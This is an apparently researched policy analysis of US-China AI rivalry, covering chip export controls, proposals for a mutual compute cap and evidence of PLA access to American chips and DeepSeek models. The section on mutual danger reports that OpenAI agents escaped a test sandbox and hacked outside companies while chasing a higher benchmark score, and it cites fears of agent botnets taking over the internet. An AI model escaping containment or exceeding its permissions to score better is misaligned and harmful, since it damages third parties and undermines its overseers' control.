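Xi outlined China's policy on international AI governance in October 2023, in the Global AI Governance Initiative. It called for keeping AI under human control, testing systems according to their level of risk and giving every country an equal right to develop the technology. It also opposed the use of "technological monopolies" and unilateral coercive measures to disrupt the AI supply chain, an objection obviously aimed at American chip controls. In Beijing's view, a country cannot cut off another's supply of computing power and then expect its help in making AI safe.

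In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks. He called for early warning systems, emergency responses and breakthroughs in high-end chips. Beijing treats these aims as compatible, whereas some American advocates of AI safety hope that fewer chips will slow China down.

At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. An action plan published at the conference called for more computing power and data centres, with help for developing countries. Three days earlier, the White House had released an AI plan that aimed to achieve American dominance and counter Chinese influence in international bodies. Xi repeated the proposal for the new organisation at the Asia-Pacific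 leaders' meeting in South Korea on 1 November, two days after he met Trump in Busan, and said AI should be a public good for the international community.

At the White House in September 2026, Xi said AI should be "always under human control", a principle he had endorsed three years earlier. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said after the summit that the two countries should not "adopt a defensive posture towards each other" in AI, according to The Korea Times.

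These proposals have found some support beyond China's usual partners. In July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, co-sponsored by the United States, on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. But wider access can conflict with safety. If a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, giving more people the means to build such models increases the danger, and the principle of equal access does not specify who should be refused. Beijing proposes to address this by grading and testing systems by risk. It has not proposed that foreigners inspect Chinese laboratories or that any country limit its compute. The proposed organisation would give China, as host, considerable influence over the agenda.

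### Why Beijing pressed less in September 2026

Under Biden, Chinese negotiators linked AI dialogue to chip controls, but in September 2026 Beijing accepted a dialogue without that link. Kyle Chan attributed its silence on the controls to confidence in Chinese chips. The Korea Times supports his explanation with an estimate by TrendForce, a research firm in Taipei, that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market will fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026. But foreign suppliers would lose share even if Chinese chips had not improved, because Washington restricts what they can sell and Beijing discourages Chinese companies from buying from them. The estimate also does not show whether Chinese companies have all the computing power they want.

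The rival explanation is that Xi kept quiet to protect the truce. According to The Straits Times, Alicia Garcia Herrero of Natixis made this argument about the November summit, saying that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls" and that Trump was Xi's best option for stopping it. She thought Chinese officials attributed the new restrictions to divisions in the administration, which gave them a reason to stay close to the president and work with the friendlier members of his team. The same motive could have applied in September, when the truce had less than two months left and negotiators were about to extend it. Xi may also have seen little point in asking. Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, said after Shenzhen that summits would not change America's basic choice to compete with China.

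Beijing's reaction to the November rule fits the truce explanation somewhat better. Beijing threatened countermeasures and then held back, which makes sense if officials were trying to save the truce. They would have had little reason to make the threat if they were confident enough to ignore chip controls. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, described the later extension of the minerals suspension as "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Chan could still be partly right, because Beijing may have learned to live with the 2022 controls and still be alarmed when Washington cuts off rented computing abroad, which Chinese developers have used to make up for what they cannot buy at home. If the truce collapses in January and Xi still does not bring up the older controls, Chan's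 account will look stronger.

### China's own controls and the charge of double standards

The August 2026 countermeasures were a response to two American agencies. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications, had restricted Chinese telecoms companies, testing laboratories, drones, routers and submarine cables, and more recently robots and power inverters. On 31 July the Department of Homeland Security added more than 40 Chinese entities to its list under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, a law against imports made with forced labour in Xinjiang. It did so the day after a video call between the two countries' chief trade negotiators. Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026) lists five Chinese responses:

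- stricter controls on exports to the United States of drone-related goods and technology with military uses
- a halt to follow-up factory inspections that Chinese certification bodies had delegated to American ones
- sanctions on American compliance-testing companies
- a national security investigation into imported printing and copying equipment
- sanctions on six American entities

Beijing condemns several of these methods when Washington uses them. The drone controls single out one country, and a security investigation into photocopiers stretches the idea of national security at least as far as an American investigation into routers. MOFCOM replied that the package was "generally restrained", that the American measures had broken the presidents' consensus, and that China had "no choice" but to respond. This is a coherent defence of retaliation, because a country can oppose economic weapons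 and still use them to make an opponent stop. China did suspend some of its measures at Busan when Washington suspended its own.

On 19 October 2026, China announced controls on tunnel boring machines that retaliation does not explain. Exporters now need a MOFCOM licence to sell the machines to "sensitive countries" with which China has territorial disputes, and Indians regard their country as the main target. According to The Straits Times' *Boring war*, companies in other countries also need Beijing's permission to pass on Chinese-made machines to those countries. If the Malaysian company in the earlier example owned such a machine, it would need China's consent to sell it to India. This requirement is long-arm jurisdiction as Guo used the term. The controls took effect on 18 November, the day after he condemned the American rule.

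Xinhua's *China imposes export controls on tunnel boring machines, adjusts dredger-related measures* (2026) reports that MOFCOM defended the tunnelling controls by saying that the machines have both civilian and military uses, that such controls follow international practice and that it will approve applications that meet the requirements. American officials say much the same about chips. By using this defence, Beijing accepts that a government may restrict a civilian product because an army could use it, and may extend the restriction to third countries. Its remaining objection to the chip rules is that they go too far, which is a question of degree and of evidence about military use.

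Chinese officials respond to the charge of double standards by accusing Washington of the same. When American agencies warned companies on 30 November about six recent Chinese decrees, MOFCOM called the decrees "defensive in nature" and said they targeted no particular country, according to Global Times. Global Times' *China rejects US business risk warning, citing double standards* reports that Mao Ning, the foreign ministry spokeswoman, said the United States "frequently rolls out" restrictive and discriminatory laws while criticising China's lawful ones. Her description of American practice is fair, but it answers one charge of hypocrisy with another. Beijing could make a better case by comparing the scale of the harm. The United States and its allies dominate the design of advanced chips and the tools for making them, and a country that cannot buy either loses far more than one that has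 to find another supplier of tunnelling machines. That argument is much weaker for rare earths, where China holds the dominant position and has used it.

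## The case for a negotiated limit on compute

The US and Chinese governments argue over who may buy American chips. A third group, mostly AI researchers, wants the two governments to negotiate limits on compute, as American and Soviet negotiators did with missiles. Each country would limit its own computing power in return for the same limit on the other's. Neither government has proposed this, and several well-known appeals for international restraint do not go that far.

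### The argument from mutual danger

Some dangers from AI threaten both countries, whichever of them builds the system, because the harm would cross borders. One is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues a goal that nobody intended and people cannot stop it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The economic damage was small, but Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Criminals could use the same abilities for automated cyberattacks, and a model that speeds up weapons research could help a small group make a biological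 weapon and start an epidemic.

Other dangers threaten only one side. Better targeting software in China's armed forces endangers the United States and its allies, but not China. This gives Washington a reason to restrict Chinese compute that Beijing cannot share, so the case for a mutual limit has to rest on accidents, attacks by third parties and the chance that fear of a rival's breakthrough starts a war.

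Even a government that takes these dangers seriously has a reason not to slow down alone. "We can't pause," Bessent said on 8 September. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, quoted the remark while urging the administration to discuss the pace of AI with Beijing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before a developer elsewhere did.

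*How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, disputes part of this, arguing that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. The United States would therefore lose less of its lead by slowing down alone, but Chinese developers also have their own methods, and nothing would stop them from using the time to overtake American companies.

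If the two countries have to slow AI development together, they need to limit something they can both count, and chips are easier to count than ideas. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, which Scher and colleagues think makes a limit practical to check. They argue that a ceiling on compute is more likely to hold than a promise about research or intentions, though it may still fail.

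### What the proposals would require

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, published a full draft agreement in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) justifies the agreement by arguing that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe". Scher and colleagues, who wrote the draft, set its limits by the number of operations in a training run. The times below assume that H100 chips run at full rated speed.

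| Operations in the training run | Rule | Time to reach this size on 10,000 H100s | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | About 28 hours | About two years |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring | About 17 minutes | About a week |
| Below 10²² | No restriction | – | – |

Developers have already trained models above the banned size. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Under the ban, both countries could keep running their existing models but would have to stop training new ones at that scale.

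To prevent secret projects, the draft forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and have the same total processing performance (TPP) as about 107 H20s. Governments would also have to find the chips that companies already own, track new ones from the factory, and check how they are used.

The United States and China would be the first members of a council that governs the agreement. Members would keep export controls but aim them mainly at countries outside the agreement. If a government persisted with a forbidden project, members could start with sanctions and then disrupt the project in other ways. The halt might last decades. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would give up the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They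 also say the political will for it does not yet exist.

Proposals of this kind predate the current trade talks. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The difference between these models matters to Beijing because the nuclear treaty lets China and four other states keep weapons that it bans for all other members, while the chemical convention applies the same ban to every member.

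Employees of the AI companies have asked for much less. In "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 of them urged Washington to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The tools would allow a slowdown if one became necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, as the blogger thezvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, but supporting the development of such tools does not commit a company to training more slowly.

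Amodei went further in September by calling for slower development, but he did not propose a mutual cap either. The third step of his plan was for democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restated this step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Under his plan, Washington would keep limiting China's compute unilaterally, and the two governments would cooperate on other matters.

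Chinese and Western scientists have come closer to a rule on compute. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior researchers, produced a joint statement in Beijing in March 2024. Its signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, and Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists. They proposed "red lines", including a ban on AI systems copying or improving themselves without human approval. They also wanted governments to register training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability. Each government would then know what its own companies were training, but registration would not cap the training or inform the other country.

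### Beijing's response

Beijing is not known to have answered the MIRI draft or the employees' letter, but it responded to Amodei. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China. Both replies addressed his plans for restricting China, not whether all developers should slow down.

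Xi had set out his approach two months earlier in a Shanghai speech on building a "just and equitable system for global AI governance", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*, 2026). The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. These statements are compatible with rules on dangerous AI, but they do not indicate whether Beijing would accept a ceiling on compute.

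Amodei's language may have made China less likely to negotiate. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a reader's letter to a Singapore newspaper, Falcucci thought it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei had called it a "grave danger". He suggested starting from what both countries stand to lose, as Washington and Moscow did in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which Amodei had mentioned.

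### The political objections

The leading country would lose the most from a cap, and Trump does not want one. He said on 13 September that "whoever wins AI, wins", and later that month that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes". Supporters of a limit reply that a lead is worth nothing if the race ends in disaster. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the risk of human extinction from future AI at around 10%.

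How much this reply persuades a president depends on how likely and how bad he thinks a disaster would be. Suppose he values winning the race at 100, losing it at 0 and a mutual limit at 60, and expects a 90% chance of winning if no disaster occurs. With a 10% risk of disaster, racing is worth 81 minus a tenth of the disaster's harm, so he should prefer the limit if he rates that harm above 210. With a 1% risk, the harm would have to exceed 2,910. Someone who thinks a disaster would mean extinction would accept the limit in both cases, while someone who thinks it would mean an expensive cyberattack might refuse it in both. People therefore disagree about a cap largely because they disagree about the danger.

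Some people who worry about the danger still want the United States to have a longer lead when it negotiates. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends extending the American lead, partly to gain leverage in negotiations, and developing verification technology so that countries that distrust each other could make agreements. But a longer American lead gives Beijing more reason to suspect that a cap would make its disadvantage permanent.

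Peter Salib, an American law professor, starts from that suspicion. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), he and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argued that China's progress made collaboration the rational American response. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026), he maintains that Beijing will never accept a deal that keeps it in second place for good. He wants Washington to threaten to throttle China to secure a deal that binds both countries. The threat might get Beijing to negotiate, but it is also close to what Chinese officials mean by containment.

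An equal ceiling on training runs would meet part of Beijing's concern, because the country with more chips could no longer use them to train a bigger model. It could still run more copies of the models it had. Negotiators could reduce that advantage by letting China buy chips for monitored data centres, much as Scher and colleagues suggest offering other countries AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Amodei's plan rules out such sales. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that, with Washington restricting compute, Beijing's obvious question about cooperating on safety was "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

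Another obstacle is that MIRI's halt might have to last decades, whereas the Busan truce ran for one year and its extension added two months. Daniel Remler, who took part in the 2024 Geneva talks for the State Department, said leaders "have to see AI in the context of every other issue", from Iran to rare earths, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. A dispute over any of those issues could end a compute agreement. Both sides would still have their chips, and a training run on 10,000 H100s could exceed the banned size in little more than a day.

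Scher and colleagues would deal with this in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Arms control developed similarly. The first SALT agreement on offensive missiles, signed in 1972, was a five-year interim arrangement, and later treaties went further. But Washington and Moscow negotiated it over more than two years in talks devoted to strategic weapons. The Super Intelligence Dialogue is part of the trade talks, and its agenda includes no limit on compute.

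American policy can also change when one faction in Washington defeats another, as the quarrel between Treasury and Commerce over chips showed. Ratifying a treaty would help, but a president could still withdraw from it, as George W. Bush did in 2002 with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, thirty years after Richard Nixon signed it. Amodei's November proposals for American legislation include speed limits to prevent AI systems from taking over the work of improving themselves. Such a law would be a further safeguard, because a president could not repeal it alone. China has no comparable safeguard, since no independent court or legislature there could hold Xi to a limit he no longer wanted.

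A fixed limit would also become less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. After two years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ today. To keep the same protection, governments would have to cut the limit on unmonitored chips from 16 H100s to about five after one year, and to less than one after three. A sudden advance would weaken the limit faster. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven. The 1972 SALT agreement had a similar weakness. It froze the number of missile launchers, and both sides then put more warheads on each missile.

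MIRI also proposes restricting research into better algorithms, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. Those restrictions would still leave existing models in use, including those behind the July hacking. Scher and colleagues write that if a trained system can already do catastrophic harm, governments must also control how people run it, and that such controls would be more invasive. In November 2025 they thought their proposed agreement would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it at once. That claim is harder to defend after another year of better models and more chips.

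### What working verification would settle

If inspectors could show reliably that neither country was training models above the limit, Bessent's objection would no longer apply, because each government could slow down knowing that the other had done the same. The fear of hidden data centres would also disappear. Short agreements would become somewhat safer, provided inspectors could detect a breach soon enough for the other side to respond.

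Inspections would not resolve Trump's objection, since a president who wants to win gains nothing from proof that neither side is advancing. They would not ease Beijing's fear of permanent second place either, because inspectors can confirm compliance with a limit even if it is unfair. Inspections also could not prevent a later American administration from withdrawing.

Better algorithms would remain a problem even if inspectors could account for every chip. Scher and colleagues would check compliance with the ban on research through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance this research. A large state could feasibly watch that many people, but interviews give a rival less assurance than a count of chips.

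The two governments could develop ways to verify a cap on compute before deciding whether to adopt one, because the work would not commit either of them to a cap. The employees' letter asked for little more than that, and Washington could grant this request with less political difficulty than any other.

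## Whether American chips strengthen the Chinese military

The two camps in Washington disagree about whether American chips in China help its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Public evidence shows that institutions working for the PLA have obtained American AI chips, usually in small numbers, and that PLA units have sought tools built on Chinese models trained on American chips. No published study is known to have measured how much either has added to China's military strength.

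### Military uses that need much compute, and uses that need little

Large language models, which read and write text, take the most compute to train. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, the basis of DeepSeek-R1, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s in about two months. Nvidia sold the H800, a variant of its H100, in China until the October 2023 controls.

An army rarely needs to train such a model from scratch, because it can fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on a small amount of specialised material. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on 100 million tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. A single server with eight H200s could do this in about an hour and a half at full rated speed. The same server would need about 24 years for the 6 × 10²⁴ operations in the earlier example of training a model from scratch.

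Running a large model also takes only one server if few people use it. Three PLA requests were for at least eight H20s to run DeepSeek-R1, according to Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers*, which summarises a Business Insider investigation. R1's 671 billion weights take up about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each, so they fit in the 768 gigabytes of memory on eight H20s. Serving thousands of officers at once would take many such servers.

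Simulations can use almost any amount of compute. To model the air around a missile, an engineer divides the space into small cells and calculates the flow through each one at successive time steps. Halving the cell width produces eight times as many cells and usually requires twice as many time steps, so the work grows sixteenfold. Some cyber operations can also use additional compute. One PLA cybersecurity unit sought A100 servers to run Hashcat, a password-guessing program, according to Thubron's *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims*. With twice as many chips, the unit could try twice as many passwords in the same time.

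Weapons usually need much less computing power than a data-centre chip provides. A small image-recognition program on a drone needs roughly 10 billion operations per picture, which at 30 pictures a second is about one three-thousandth of an H100's rated speed. Neowin reports that the PLA sought a Jetson, Nvidia's small computing module, for a 15 kg robot dog, but later withdrew the request. Guidance can need even less, since American cruise missiles were steering by stored terrain maps in the 1980s. Controls on data-centre chips therefore do little to stop China from building guided missiles or drones that recognise targets, but they can affect how it trains large models and how many detailed simulations it runs.

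### American chips in procurement records

PLA units publish many of their requests for bids, and researchers have searched these requests for American hardware. Before the 2022 controls, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) identified 97 AI chips in PLA purchase records, nearly all designed by American companies. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), also from CSET, examined thousands of requests from 2023 and 2024 and found that the PLA was still seeking American chips.

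Later reviews cover more years or more institutions. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* extended the CSET work into 2026. Costello's (2026) *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* used the database of WireScreen, a company that researches Chinese firms. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* gives Costello's count of Nvidia requests. Two news agency reports published in The Straits Times focused on universities, Reuters' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* and Bloomberg's *Nvidia's AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military*.

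| Review | Records examined | American chips found |
|---|---|---|
| McFaul and Bresnick | Thousands of AI-related PLA documents from about three years | Hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware, 2023–2026 |
| Costello | More than 3,800 military and government records on high-end computing | 540 requests for specific models, 2019–2025, nearly half for the A100 or A800 |
| Reuters, in The Straits Times | 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 | Universities and institutes buying or renting restricted Nvidia chips, several with close defence links |
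| Bloomberg, in The Straits Times | Records dating back to 2011 | Seven military-linked universities seeking H200s; more than 25 universities and labs using or seeking older chips |

The reviews draw on overlapping records, so adding these figures together could count some requests more than once. Costello's 540 requests are about one for every seven records, but he selected records about high-end chips and computing, so the ratio does not describe PLA purchasing in general. His count also begins three years before the 2022 controls and includes requests for chips that BIS had not yet restricted.

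Some requests were openly military. McFaul and Bresnick describe a PLA laboratory that asked for 16 H100s in May 2025 to help model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. In July 2024 another unit asked for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, equal to about 1,140 processor cores running for a year, and required a supplier that could provide Nvidia V100s or A100s.

University purchases are harder to interpret. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an does research on military aircraft and missiles and has been on the Entity List since 2001. Its management school bought two H200s in October 2026 for about $123,000. But its cybersecurity school rented two servers with eight H200s each to fine-tune and train models, and another of its institutes bought time on at least 24 A100s for structural and fluid-dynamics simulations. Reuters does not report what the simulations were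 for, and the same methods apply to both airliners and missiles.

### Requests, awards and deliveries

Contract awards are stronger evidence than requests because they show that a supplier promised chips, not only that a buyer wanted them. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) found that at least 23 Chinese companies listed as Nvidia partners had won bids from institutions that Washington had blacklisted for military ties. It warned that the awards did not show that the goods arrived or that every deal included Nvidia products. Nvidia replied that any company may join its partner network and that members do not necessarily receive its chips.

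Some evidence suggests that many suppliers did deliver. Chinese law requires public buyers to check that a supplier can fill an order before announcing the winner, according to the Reuters report. Bloomberg found several blacklisted institutions stating on their websites that they already used older Nvidia chips. Reuters also found 35 patents that mentioned using A100s, most of them from the National University of Defense Technology and other military research institutions, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's autonomous military combat drone powered by DeepSeek highlights Nvidia reliance*. A patent describing work on a particular chip is better evidence that an institution had the chip than a request for bids, though the institutions may have bought those chips before the controls.

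The WireScreen records, together with the patents and the institutions' own statements, leave little doubt that military researchers in China have American AI chips. Costello went further, telling The New York Times that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. As Thubron points out, that claim is too strong for records of attempted purchases.

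The number of chips the PLA has obtained is less certain. Gregory Allen, who worked on military AI at the Pentagon, told NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026) that billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China, some of them at military AI research organisations. His total includes civilian as well as military buyers. Thubron reports that many of the military records concern a single eight-chip server or rented time. If all 540 of Costello's requests had been for one such server and had succeeded, the PLA would have obtained about 4,300 chips, or about half a percent of the chips that Commerce had approved for Chinese buyers by May 2026. The true number could be lower, because units may repeat requests that fail, or higher, because the PLA does not publish its most secret purchases.

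### Chinese models trained on American chips

A soldier who uses DeepSeek benefits from the chips that trained it, even if the PLA never owned those chips. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so a military unit can download them, fine-tune them and run them on its own server without the company's help.

PLA units have asked for this repeatedly. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, from October 2025, found dozens of PLA procurement documents from the previous six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Reuters had seen a dozen such tenders from that year and only one that named Qwen, a rival model from Alibaba, according to the Taipei Times (2025). McFaul and Bresnick describe several uses:

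- translation, document analysis and the study of flight paths
- command of a group of unmanned vehicles
- a cyber training system with "intelligent attack" functions
- a system for propaganda and "psychological attack"

In 2025 Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, unveiled the P60, an autonomous military vehicle that uses DeepSeek, according to Tom's Hardware, though its details are secret.

In June 2025 an unnamed State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence services, beyond letting them use its published models (Taipei Times, 2025). The official said that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and the wider defence industry. Reuters could not verify the records, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*. In a brief rebuttal, China's defence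 ministry called the allegations "slander and smear", according to *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use* (Jiang, 2025).

In January 2026 Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick that records from Nvidia showed its engineers had helped DeepSeek train models more efficiently on H800s in 2024. He acknowledged that there had been no public sign of military use of DeepSeek's technology at the time, and that Nvidia had treated DeepSeek as an ordinary commercial customer. The committee's finding shows that American engineers, as well as American chips, contributed to a model that PLA units later sought, but it does not show that Nvidia knowingly helped the PLA.

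The evidence for this indirect route is stronger than the evidence for large military purchases of chips. Officials can refuse to license a chip for a missile laboratory, but they cannot stop the laboratory from downloading a model that a licensed civilian company trained and published. The PLA also has many direct suppliers. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found 1,560 organisations that had won at least one AI-related PLA contract in 2023 and 2024. The leading winners were state-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing military ties, but private companies also won contracts.

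Newer Chinese models may rely less on American hardware. McFaul and Bresnick note that Zhipu, another Chinese developer, reportedly trains models on Huawei's chips. If the PLA adopts those models, it will still benefit from China's civilian AI industry, but less from Nvidia.

### How much the chips and models add

Nvidia says American chips make no military difference to China. In response to the Bloomberg review, a spokesperson called it "silly" to think the PLA would rely on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" (graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia makes). The company says China has enough domestic chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare". Jensen Huang has also argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk.

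Huang's argument is persuasive for a chip inside a weapon, because a commander would not want a missile to depend on a part that an enemy might have tampered with or could stop supplying. The argument is much weaker for training and simulation, because neither a finished model nor a finished missile needs the chips used to develop it. Chinese buyers have also not behaved as Huang says they should. Costello found that suppliers frequently disguised American accelerators inside "domestic" server systems, which suggests that some buyers still preferred them despite official pressure to buy Chinese. The preference is not universal, since the CSET researchers found many documents that required domestic technology.

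Nvidia adds that restricted chips are of little military use without its support, software and maintenance. That may be true of a large data centre, but a laboratory with one server can keep working with widely available software. A commercial developer that does receive support can also publish a model that the military could use.

The claim about domestic supply is harder to test. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, said in its 2026 report that Chinese chips still lag behind Nvidia's and AMD's. *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026) quotes its judgement that the resulting gap in compute is "substantial, largely due to U.S. export controls". But that gap is national, and China could have too few chips for its commercial AI companies and still have plenty for its army, since Beijing can put the army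 first. If the PLA needs only a few thousand chips, domestic production could probably supply them, even if each chip were much weaker than an H200.

Supporters of denying chips to China have two replies. Thubron cites analysts who warn that even a laboratory with a few chips can adapt published models for cyber operations or autonomous weapons. This is correct, but it also means that denying chips directly to the military has limited value, because a determined buyer can usually obtain eight. The better reply is that the PLA needs few chips because civilian developers have already done the expensive training. McFaul and Bresnick argue that slowing those developers would therefore slow the PLA too.

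How much denying China American chips would slow the PLA depends on which AI models the PLA can still get. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had built a tool called ChatBIT on Llama, a model whose weights the American company Meta had published. A PLA unit without a strong Chinese model could do the same with a newer American one, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and chip controls cannot prevent this. Denying China the chips would widen the military gap most if Chinese developers fell behind and American companies kept their best models' weights private.

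There is little evidence of actual military gains. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese researchers have said that AI can finish in seconds a planning task that often takes a team 48 hours, but the resulting plan may still be bad. Human review would also take up some of the time saved if the PLA followed the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described after Shenzhen. The Pentagon said in its December 2025 annual report on the Chinese military that Chinese developers had narrowed the gap with the leading American language models. That gives the PLA better models to work with, but does not show how well it uses them.

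McFaul and Bresnick conclude that greater access to American compute "will likely strengthen China's military AI capabilities". That conclusion is justified, because the PLA wants the technology and has found uses for it. But they concede that they cannot assess how much the PLA uses American chips. Their evidence supports Pottinger's warning that the chips would strengthen China's military, but not his claim that H200 sales would "supercharge" its modernisation.

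### What disclosure would settle

Nvidia and its server makers could do the most to establish how many chips the PLA has. If investigators obtained serial numbers from the servers in question, the companies could check them against their sales records and identify the first buyer and the date of sale. Washington could also name the recipients of licensed chips. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, in China in the third quarter, according to Stan. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that lawmakers plan to release a transcript of Huang's nearly 12 hours of closed testimony on 1 December. The transcript may clarify what he knew about diverted chips, but he often answered that he did not know or recall.

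The State Department could publish the 150 or more procurement references to DeepSeek, with dates and buyers. Outsiders could then distinguish units that had only downloaded a free model from those that had hired the company. Evidence of paid military work would give BIS a reason to block chip sales to DeepSeek that it might license for an ordinary developer.

American researchers could examine part of the chips' effect on capability without China's help. They could set the same tasks, such as analysing satellite images or finding flaws in software, for Chinese models trained on Nvidia chips and others trained on Huawei chips. The comparison would be imperfect because the models also differ in data and methods, but a small difference in performance would weaken the military case for withholding American chips. Only the PLA, and perhaps foreign intelligence services, can observe whether PLA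 officers make better decisions with these tools.

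## Rented computing, smuggled chips and copied models

Refusing to sell American chips to Chinese developers matters less if they can get the same computing power elsewhere. Chinese companies have rented American chips in third countries and bought smuggled ones. American laboratories and the White House say they have also trained models on the answers of American models. The US government restricted the rentals in November 2026. Smuggling was already illegal and has continued. Rules written for chips don't cover copying a model through its answers.

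### Why renting looked lawful

A company that rents computing power sends data and programs over a network to a data centre and gets the results back, but the chips don't move. American export rules cover goods, software and technology that move from one place or person to another, and BIS had advised that computing as a service fell outside them. In October 2023, BIS required licences to export advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. But National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the rule did not specify whether this covered chips that a Chinese company only rented.

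The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision issued by GAO, Congress's audit office. For the next 18 months, a Chinese company appeared free to rent an Nvidia H100 chip in Malaysia, though it could not lawfully buy one without a licence.

The business grew quickly. According to National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced American AI chips. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai developer, was to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips in a data centre in Jakarta. At a total processing performance (TPP) of 36,000 each, those chips have the same combined TPP as about 5,200 H100s.

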